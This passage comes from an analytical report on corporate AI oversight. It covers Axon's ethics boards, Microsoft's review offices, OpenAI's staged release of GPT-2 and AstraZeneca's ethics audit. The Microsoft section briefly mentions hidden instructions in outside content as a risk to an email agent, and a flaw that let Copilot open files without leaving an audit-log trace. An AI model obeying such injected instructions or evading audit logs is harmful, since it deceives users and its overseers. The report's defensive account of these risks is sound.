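In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are academics, community leaders and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain, and it reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as independent, but The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that an Axon executive vice president was leading it. At the time, reporters found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon has since posted a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

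Axon did not abandon the armed drone. In April 2023 it still described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that held Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the project, and Axon opposed the proposal. As of September 2023, Axon was not selling a Taser drone and said the work was at an early stage.

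Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial to start the next day. Up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with police images while recording. The officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues checked possible matches later, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The Associated Press reported that 6,341 people were on a list of those with safety warnings and another 724 were wanted on serious warrants.

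In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) insisted that this was field research and "not a launch". He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that oversight was clearer than in 2019. He said Axon would test outside the United States first and apply the lessons to later trials, including American ones. He mentioned "insights" from the new council but did not disclose its advice.

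Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot could be a good idea, but not without transparency and public debate. He wanted Axon to release the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy. Axon replied that people would review every match and that the trial would help it learn how to train the reviewers. It also conceded that distance, lighting and camera angle could reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. In 2019 the board had made equal performance a condition of any deployment. The trial scanned the faces of real passers-by, though Axon can fairly say that a trial with silent cameras is not full deployment.

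The local approvals were also disputed. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the trial in September 2025 and raised no objection. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement, and warned that she had not approved the trial. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the police answered that the law required them to submit an assessment but not to get permission. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that in April 2026 she was still reviewing the project and the police had not yet reported their results.

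In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a longer battery life. The announcement does not mention face recognition, but such improvements weaken the technical limits that had made Axon's 2019 promise relatively easy to keep.

### Advice and resignation as forms of pressure

Smith's argument against giving the board a veto has some merit. A panel whose members a company picks for their scepticism is useful for finding objections, but it is not an obvious choice for deciding what police forces may buy. The board itself wanted legislators to make such decisions. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, told The Markup that law had to be the "backstop" because ethics advice is not binding.

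A company can take advice seriously without being bound by it. Axon could have promised to wait a month after a negative vote, or to publish the board's reasons before acting. Either rule would have left the final decision with Smith and prevented the rush after Uvalde. Axon's promise to consult the board included no waiting period and no penalty for breaking it, so members could enforce it only by going public or resigning.

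The resignations seem to have worked in the short term. Friedman and colleagues say Axon paused the drone project in response to them. WIRED's dates put the pause a day before the resignations became public, but Protocol had already reported on Saturday that members were thinking of leaving, so the threat of resignations may have been enough. Public anger probably mattered too. The digital-rights group EFF (2022), whose employee Jennifer Lynch was one of the nine who resigned, thanked both the board members and the people who had complained online. The record does not show how much each contributed.

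The members could resign only once, and by leaving they gave up their access to Axon's plans and their claim to be consulted. In 2019 the board had expected to reconsider face recognition as the technology improved. When Axon resumed testing it six years later, the board's former chair was criticising the trial in the press. Staying might have achieved no more, since Axon had just shown that it would override the members, and their continued membership would have lent their reputations to the drone. But although the resignations led to a pause in the drone project, they left no comparable body to contest later projects.

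Of the four conditions for a working arrangement, the board met the first by finding serious problems. It partly met the second, because Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years despite demand from police, though the company gave up no finished product. The board failed the third because it did not survive its first public clash with the chief executive. On the fourth, outsiders can check much of the story in the board's reports and Axon's announcements, but not what happened to the social-media tool.

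| Question | AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Axon chose the first members, who helped choose the rest. Axon paid them and contributed to the cost of staffing. | Axon set it up, and one of its executives led it in 2023. |
| What may they see? | Products in development, with detailed answers from engineers. | A limited number of early-stage products each year. |
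| What can they stop? | Nothing. | Nothing, as far as Axon has disclosed. |
| May they publish? | Yes, about products that Axon had made public. Unreleased products stayed confidential. | Axon has posted a report for 2023. The members' own rights are unclear. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | Axon could ignore its promises. Mass resignation ended the board. | Axon has announced no outside limit on its power to do so. |
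| What did it change in fact? | It helped keep face recognition off Axon's cameras until 2025. Its members' resignations contributed to a pause in the drone project. | Smith cites its insights on the Edmonton trial but names no resulting change. |

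## Microsoft: an internal ethics committee and a review office

Microsoft has relied mainly on its own employees to check its AI work, whereas Axon brought in outsiders. The company's Aether Committee began advising senior executives in 2016. A separate Office of Responsible AI began writing company-wide rules and reviewing risky projects in 2019, and was still doing so in 2026. The arrangement has outlasted the DeepMind and Axon panels, but the reviewers work for the executives whose decisions they check.

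### The committee, the office and the champions

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, the name stands for AI and ethics in engineering and research. The committee brought together Microsoft's experts in technology, ethics, law and policy, and each of its working groups took one subject. In 2017 the group on "sensitive uses" proposed three criteria for sending a project to special review, which have barely changed since. A project qualifies for review if its use or misuse could cause serious physical or psychological injury, damage someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights.

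Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and handed it the sensitive-use reviews. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the office. Her staff and Aether's experts wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which turns Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements for product teams. Aether now mainly advises on new problems.

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest rewrite of the Standard, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Some requirements apply to every AI product and others only in particular situations, such as when an agent carries out tasks for a user. For the first time, the Standard also covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Microsoft's staff may not deploy any of these applications that fall into a "restricted" category.

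The office depends on "champions" to apply the rules across the company. In a training course for other organisations, Microsoft explains that managers nominate these employees from engineering and sales teams. The champions do this work on top of their full-time jobs, and their role is to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which sits above the champions. The senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive cases, and a board committee receives regular updates.

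### A face-recognition request

Another part of the course, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, follows one request through the system. A law-enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in the company's central reporting tool, which routed them to a champion.

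At this stage a champion gathers the facts, assesses the likely effects on people and looks for a precedent. In this case the champion consulted the Office of Responsible AI, the account teams and the customer, and all three uses went to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. Cases too difficult for that group can go to the full committee and then to the senior leadership team.

The working group judged each use separately. It refused to support the traffic-stop system because the technology was too immature to prevent harm when it made mistakes. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found more errors on women and minorities. The group allowed a proof of concept for the prisons, provided that people kept control over the system and that the customer trained its staff and consulted Microsoft again before using the system for anything else.

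Smith gave a similar account at Stanford University in April 2019, according to *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters story carried by VOA. He said that a California agency had wanted to scan the face of anyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. "We said this technology is not your answer," he said. Microsoft had also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free, but had agreed to supply an American prison.

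The two accounts may describe the same case, but they differ in places. In the course, the customer dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problems, whereas Smith said Microsoft had rejected the request. The course also describes one agency asking for both the traffic-stop and prison systems, while Smith seems to have described two customers. Microsoft declined to name the customers it had turned down, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

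Even so, the refusals are the best evidence that the reviews change decisions, because Microsoft gave up sales. They did not amount to a general policy, and in December 2018 Microsoft stopped short of ruling out sales to police. It announced a halt to sales of face recognition to US police departments only on 11 June 2020, a day after Amazon announced a one-year pause and a few days after IBM left the market (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Smith said the halt would last until a national law governed the technology. The case reviews may have prepared Microsoft for that step, but the timing suggests that its competitors' decisions and public pressure mattered more.

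### What the case studies credit

Cussins Newman's Berkeley case study, which drew on an interview with Horvitz, credits the involvement of senior executives and the ways ordinary staff could reach them. Employees in any department could raise a concern through the Ask-AETHER service, according to Wright. The committee and its seven working groups then wrote reports for senior management. Cussins Newman said Aether illustrated the need for ethical leadership from the top, according to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*.

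Her study also covers a much larger deal than the police request, the $10 billion contract Microsoft won in 2019 to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud computing. Microsoft held that its AI principles allowed military work if the systems were safe, reliable and accountable. Wright reports that Aether apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. VentureBeat adds that the committee helped write Microsoft's internal policy on defence contracts. Aether may therefore have influenced the terms on which Microsoft works for the military, but there is no sign that it put the contract at risk.

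The World Economic Forum's study focuses more on company culture. Green and Lim trace Microsoft's efforts to the failure of Tay, a 2016 Twitter chatbot that users manipulated into posting abuse. Microsoft apologised publicly and later set up central teams and local champions, following the model it already used for privacy, security and accessibility. It also gave staff tools, including a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which product teams imagine how their work could hurt people.

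Green and Lim also describe an incentive for individual employees. In a group called Cognition, each person agreed a responsible-AI goal with a manager, who reviewed it in the twice-yearly performance assessment. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than the champions' advice does, because employees have to explain their actions to someone who can affect their careers. Green and Lim say that several products might have been "designed in a less responsible way" without these efforts, but they had no comparison to test this.

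### What the numbers leave out

Sensitive-use reviews are now nearly three times as frequent as in 2023. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (May 2023) reported roughly 600 reviews since 2019, almost 150 of them in the previous 11 months, and nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI. By the 2026 transparency report, the team had processed more than 1,900 submissions, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 percent of these recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers.

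A broader check covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same year. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to this step. Without them, a team wanting a quick release could describe its product as low-risk.

These figures measure the reviewers' workload. The report's account of the reviews does not give the number of projects that they stopped, delayed or substantially changed. Horvitz's history and the training course both state that reviews have led Microsoft to decline some work, but neither says how often. A count of refusals by type of use would show far more about the office's influence, and Microsoft could publish one without naming customers.

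The 2026 report shows how a review can influence a design. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needed a sensitive-use review because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified hidden instructions in outside content as one of the main risks. The product team made Cowork flag suspicious content and get the user's permission before sending or changing anything. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Microsoft also reviewed Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records, before releasing it to selected American adults.

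Both products reached the market, as did the image models whose testing the report describes at length. These examples show reviewers making products safer, but they don't show whether the reviewers could have stopped a product that executives wanted. Outsiders also can't check how much the reviews changed, because the report doesn't include the designs from before the reviews.

One recent sign of commercial restraint comes from outside Microsoft's own publications. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model Amid Safety*, reported that Microsoft had limited a competitor's model to a preview on its cloud because of safety concerns. That may have cost Microsoft some sales for a time, but it is weak evidence about the review office because the office's part in the decision is unknown.

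### The ethics team and the race with Google

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, separate from the Office of Responsible AI, which helped designers apply the principles to products. The team designed Judgment Call, one of the tools that the World Economic Forum's study praised. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it on 6 March 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

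Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the first cut. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, said that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he was moving much of the team elsewhere. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered, "I don't think I will." He also said that the team was evolving and would not disappear, but it was gone five months later.

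At the time, Microsoft was trying to win search users from Google and had told investors that each percentage point of market share it took would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery named, was also a leader of the Responsible AI Council. This complicates the Berkeley study's lesson about leadership from the top, because the executives whose backing gives an internal office its influence can also decide that speed matters more.

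In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, the team's researchers warned that users could imitate living artists almost perfectly by typing their names. They suggested blocking those names or creating a marketplace to sell the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but did not make clear whether it had adopted either proposal.

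Microsoft defended the layoffs by telling Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reported the same defence. The figure of nearly 350 staff two months later makes it plausible. But a higher headcount doesn't address former team members' more specific complaint that product designers didn't know how to apply the office's principles without help.

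### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on technology from OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a statement for a British government summit on AI safety. Once a model passed certain capability thresholds, staff from both companies documented its risks and the tests and safeguards they had used. The board reviewed these documents before the model was first released or used in a product. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product.

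According to the statement, the board had reviewed GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The statement's description of the board left out an earlier test in India. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* covered early signs of this test, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out. These signs suggested that Microsoft had tried its chatbot on Indian users in late 2022, months before the Western launch, and that the chatbot had misbehaved there too.

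In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an investigation by The New Yorker in April 2026 reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know they were taking part.

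Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be literally true, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test but before the public launch. But a pre-release review is meant to happen before the public uses a model. Microsoft's own experts were also studying GPT-4 during this period. According to Horvitz's history, an Aether study gave product teams guidance months before the model became generally available. The company had people who understood the risks and a board to review them, but neither stopped a product team from giving users the model.

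### The Israeli military's use of Azure

A customer can also use an approved service in a way that Microsoft did not foresee. In May 2025, after press reports and protests by employees, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

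On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft then commissioned a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report. Microsoft had turned off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

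Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's data, which the company promises to keep private. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. This reasonably explains why the first review missed the problem, but it also means the company's assurance in May rested on limited evidence. Once reporters supplied the missing facts, Microsoft acted within two months against an important government customer.

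### What an internal office can catch

Sensitive-use review works best when an employee recognises a proposal as risky before Microsoft has committed itself. The police request was such a case, because the proposed use was explicit, the danger was well known, and someone entered it in the system. The main advantage of an internal office is this early access, which lets it ask for changes during design. Axon's board had some of this access, but it met only a few times a year and could not have handled hundreds of cases.

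The same process is much weaker after a sale, because nobody can report a use they can't see. An ordinary cloud storage contract may not look like an AI project, and what the customer stores may change later. Outsiders who discover technical faults can formally report them to Microsoft's security response centre, which received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. But the people in those Azure recordings could not have used such a channel, because they had no way of knowing where their calls were stored.

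The India test was a different kind of failure, because people inside both companies knew about it but lacked the power to stop it or the right to tell the public. Microsoft has since revised its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, which may help employees report a similar breach inside the company, but the revised policy does not give the office the right to publish its findings.

Microsoft's reviewers have a better record than the outside panels on the second and third conditions for a working arrangement. They refused business that the company could have taken, and the office has continued for seven years. Its survival is less impressive because there is no public record of it blocking a product that senior executives badly wanted. The outside panels did better on the fourth condition, since DeepMind's reviewers and Axon's board published their reasoning. Almost all the favourable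 evidence about Microsoft comes from the company itself, while journalists and former employees brought the most serious failures to light.

| Question | Aether and the Office of Responsible AI | Joint Deployment Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | Microsoft. Managers also nominate the champions. | Microsoft and OpenAI set it up together. |
| What may they see? | Product plans, tests and customer requests that employees submit. They cannot freely inspect customers' data. | Documents on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, which the two companies prepare. |
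| What can they stop? | They can advise against a project, and the Standard bans some uses. Senior leaders decide the hardest cases. | It was supposed to review models before release, but Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without its approval. |
| May they publish? | Microsoft decides what to publish. Its annual report describes selected cases. | The companies have described its process but have not published its reviews. |
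| Who can change or end the arrangement? | Microsoft's leaders, who closed the separate ethics and society team in 2023. | The two companies. |
| What did it change in fact? | By Microsoft's account, it refused face recognition for traffic stops and limited its use in prisons. It also added safeguards to products such as Copilot Cowork. | It reviewed GPT-4, but no public record shows what the review changed. |

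## OpenAI in 2019: releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI, an AI company that began as a nonprofit, released its language model GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019. It withheld the most capable version while its staff and four university groups studied how people might misuse it. OpenAI announced its doubts and explained each step publicly, unlike Microsoft's reviewers, who worked mostly in private.

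GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and by 2024 a model of its class cost around $20 to train, as Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). The 2019 case is no guide to how OpenAI decides on releases today. But companies still release new systems to some people first and watch what happens, and the GPT-2 record is unusually clear about who made each decision and on what evidence.

### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

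GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, so it can continue any opening a user gives it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Users usually needed a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*, which warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code, but published the smallest model and a research paper. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many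 did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

The fullest inside account is Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said that colleagues had tried the model during 2018, and that people urged him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, he was alarmed when the model wrote fake news about Brexit on his laptop.

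Cameron also gave two reasons that had less to do with the dangers of GPT-2 itself. Staff expected later models to be riskier and wanted researchers to get used to caution early, so the decision was partly symbolic. They had also read a blog post in which Google researchers called writing long, realistic articles an exciting application of a related system, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion first. These motives made the decision harder to judge on evidence, because proof that GPT-2 was harmless would have addressed only the worry about misuse.

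### Four releases in nine months

| Date | Model size | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models and a simple detector |
| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

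OpenAI had not announced these stages in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. It also listed the factors behind the May release: how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others might publish something similar, evidence of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and expert advice. It set no threshold for any of these factors, so outsiders could not tell what result would stop the next release.

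### The checks between releases

OpenAI gave four university groups access to larger models before it released them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's news stories. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute tested the model's use for extremist propaganda. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the model's text.

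OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), summarised its contract with partners. The partners could use the model only for purposes OpenAI had approved, and they had to report on their work every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

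OpenAI's own staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. This method could detect amateurs who talk in public, but not skilled criminals or state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this gap and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

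According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had also spoken by August with more than five competing groups that had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were difficult because they touched on company secrets and OpenAI often did not know whom to approach.

### What the partners found

In an early survey by the Cornell partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

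Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without human selection of the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models, and the researchers asked 200 people per model to rate one story each. On a ten-point scale, mean credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories scored higher. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away. All the stories continued the same article about a seized North Korean ship, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

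The small gap in credibility between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the full one, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. This reasoning is sound but limited, because it compares each model only with the one already public. A developer could move in small steps to releasing a model it would have refused to release at the outset. In this case, the larger rise in credibility had come with the model OpenAI released in August.

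The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white-supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings. The resulting models produced text that mostly stayed true to each ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it in a small test. OpenAI's own best detector was right about 95 percent of the time on text from the full model. In August, OpenAI had said that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Even a small error rate would produce too many false alarms on a platform that checks millions of genuine posts.

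OpenAI released the full model anyway. Its final report includes research from Cornell and Middlebury but no results from Oregon or Texas. In August it had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but there is no public sign that any finding delayed a release. OpenAI had never specified what evidence would be enough to change its plans, and it evidently judged the evidence of propaganda and weak detection insufficient.

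### Objections from researchers

Some researchers called the affair a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists, and in 2019 it was moving away from its nonprofit form and raising money. One researcher mocked the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous by pointing out how narrowly it had beaten the previous record on a standard test. Shevlane partly defends OpenAI, arguing that a new capability brings both credit and risk, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its own work without seeming to boast. VentureBeat reported that Cussins Newman gave OpenAI credit for encouraging developers to consider the ethics of a release.

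The lack of misuse by November seems to support the critics, but nine months of watching public forums could not settle the matter. Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, looked back on the decision in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. According to Willison, he applied to AI a traders' warning that people who are right about what will happen are often wrong about when.

Researchers also objected that they could not test claims about a model they did not have. Delay also holds back benefits. Wright gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who needed only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, work that could have begun earlier. OpenAI's main answer was its partnership programme. One employee told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government. That is a good reason to bring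 in social scientists, but it doesn't justify excluding other researchers.

The restrictions also encouraged copying. OpenAI offered Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington only limited access, so they built their own model, Grover, in under two months. It could both write and detect fake news. Two graduate students at Brown University who wanted to study GPT-2 also failed to get access. On 22 August they published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, two days after OpenAI said nobody had yet done so. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, in September.

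Google made this copying easier by giving the Brown students free computing power. The students valued it at $500,000, although one of them thought a frugal team could have managed on less than $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its chips. If he was right, Google's effort to sell its chips undermined OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2.

Hugging Face and AI21 Labs cooperated by holding back their larger models, although AI21 thought OpenAI was overstating the risk. Lawfare reported that the Grover team initially did the same, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and planned to publish it. A call with Clark did not change his mind, but a researcher at another institute persuaded him that restraint would set a useful precedent for more dangerous systems. His model later proved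 much weaker than GPT-2.

OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2 and thought even a delay was worthwhile. Shevlane, who discloses that he joined OpenAI's competitor DeepMind after drafting his thesis, calls the result a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download a comparable model. Cameron admitted to him that the spread of such models contributed to the final release.

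### From staged downloads to limited access

*GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, credits OpenAI's decision with starting that debate. But OpenAI soon changed its method, because it could not take back a model that people had downloaded. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, through an interface that sent users' text to the model on OpenAI's servers, so users never received a copy. OpenAI could monitor how they used it, vet developers and cut off anyone who broke the rules. One employee told Shevlane that this dealt with "unfinished business from GPT-2".

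In 2021, OpenAI also released CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, in stages. Outsiders used the early version to steer image generators, a use OpenAI had not thought much about, and the company considered it in later planning. CLIP is a better example than GPT-2 of a developer learning something unexpected from an early release.

The online post *Staged release* observes that the term has grown vaguer since GPT-2. Some recent releases start with the finished system but limit who can use it, instead of starting with a weaker version. Microsoft did this with Grok 4 in 2025 and Copilot Cowork in 2026. A company can withdraw access more easily than it can recall a downloaded model, but outsiders have less to examine than they did in 2019, when anyone could download and test the smaller GPT-2 models.

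### Who could hold OpenAI to account

OpenAI set the criteria, chose the partners and judged the evidence. It showed a draft of its February announcement to outsiders, including Ryan Calo, who later resigned from Axon's ethics board, but they could only comment and had no vote. Bovens describes three stages of accountability. OpenAI did well at the first, informing people, and fairly well at the second, debating with them. At the third, judgement with possible consequences, it faced only criticism and damage to its reputation.

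The groups that could copy GPT-2 had the most power over OpenAI, because they could make its caution pointless by publishing their own models. But nobody outside OpenAI could stop it from releasing a model too early.

Salesforce's release of CTRL shows that consulting outsiders does not necessarily solve this problem. Before the release, the company asked for advice from staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil-society groups. It presented this consultation as an alternative to governing itself. The staff supplied a list of questions but did not recommend releasing the model, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential. OpenAI also set the terms of its consultations, but it published far more of its evidence.

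Staged release met the first condition for a working arrangement, because the partners found real grounds for concern. It failed the second, because their findings did not visibly change a decision. Delay also cost OpenAI no sales, since it was giving the model away. Staged release lasted through all four planned stages despite criticism and copying, but nobody with power over it tried to stop a release that OpenAI wanted. It did better than most arrangements on the fourth condition, because outsiders could test the released models and read the partners' research, although they had to trust OpenAI about its forum monitoring and private talks.

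| Question | Staged release of GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the overseers? | OpenAI's staff ran the process, and OpenAI chose the four university partners. Its summary of their contract mentions no pay. |
| What may they see? | Partners could study larger models before release, for approved projects only. Other researchers had to wait. |
| What can they stop? | Nothing. OpenAI alone decided on each release. |
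| May they publish? | Yes, with OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. |
| Who can change or end the arrangement? | OpenAI, which introduced the stages after the first release. Either side could end a partnership with 30 days' notice. |
| What did it change in fact? | It delayed public access to a comparable model by some months and led several other developers to hold models back. No known partner finding changed the schedule. |

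## AstraZeneca: an ethics audit observed by researchers

AstraZeneca, a drug company based in Cambridge, England, hired an outside firm in late 2021 to check whether it was following its own written principles for the ethical use of data and AI. Two Oxford researchers watched the company prepare for the audit and go through it.

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms. AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. It builds some of these systems and gets others from suppliers and research partners. The case is therefore better evidence about running an audit inside a large company than about controlling the most capable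 models.

### What the researchers could see

The researchers followed the company for 12 months. They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and sat in when the auditors questioned staff. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, taking notes instead of recording. They found new interviewees through earlier ones, so they may have missed employees who had little to do with the audit.

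AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship that Oxford University administered. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that such funding can put pressure on researchers to report what a company wants to hear. They also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the auditor, which they identify only as a leading professional services firm.

The companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), has closer ties to the company. Three of the five people who wrote it worked in AstraZeneca's research data office and had led the introduction of its AI rules. The paper presents the company's experience as a guide for managers elsewhere. Like other company-assisted studies, both papers are most credible when they report what went wrong.

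### From principles to audit

AstraZeneca's board published the principles in November 2020, after more than six months of consultation with executives, developers and outside experts. They require the company's use of data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centred and socially beneficial. A compliance document listed more specific commitments for each principle, such as using "robust, inclusive datasets". Staff had an online playbook on how to develop, test and introduce AI systems. The company also created a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service.

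The auditors assessed how the company as a whole governed AI and looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used it. For both parts of the audit, they interviewed decision-makers and reviewed samples of documents. They did not examine code or datasets, or test what any system produced. One employee said of the questions, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes/no checklist. A checklist would have made departments easier to compare, but staff could have filled it in without thinking. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most useful when the auditors and the company's experts argued over how to measure a model's properties.

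The audit's results went to decision-makers inside AstraZeneca. Neither paper lists the auditors' conclusions or recommendations, so outsiders know much more about how the audit worked than about what it found.

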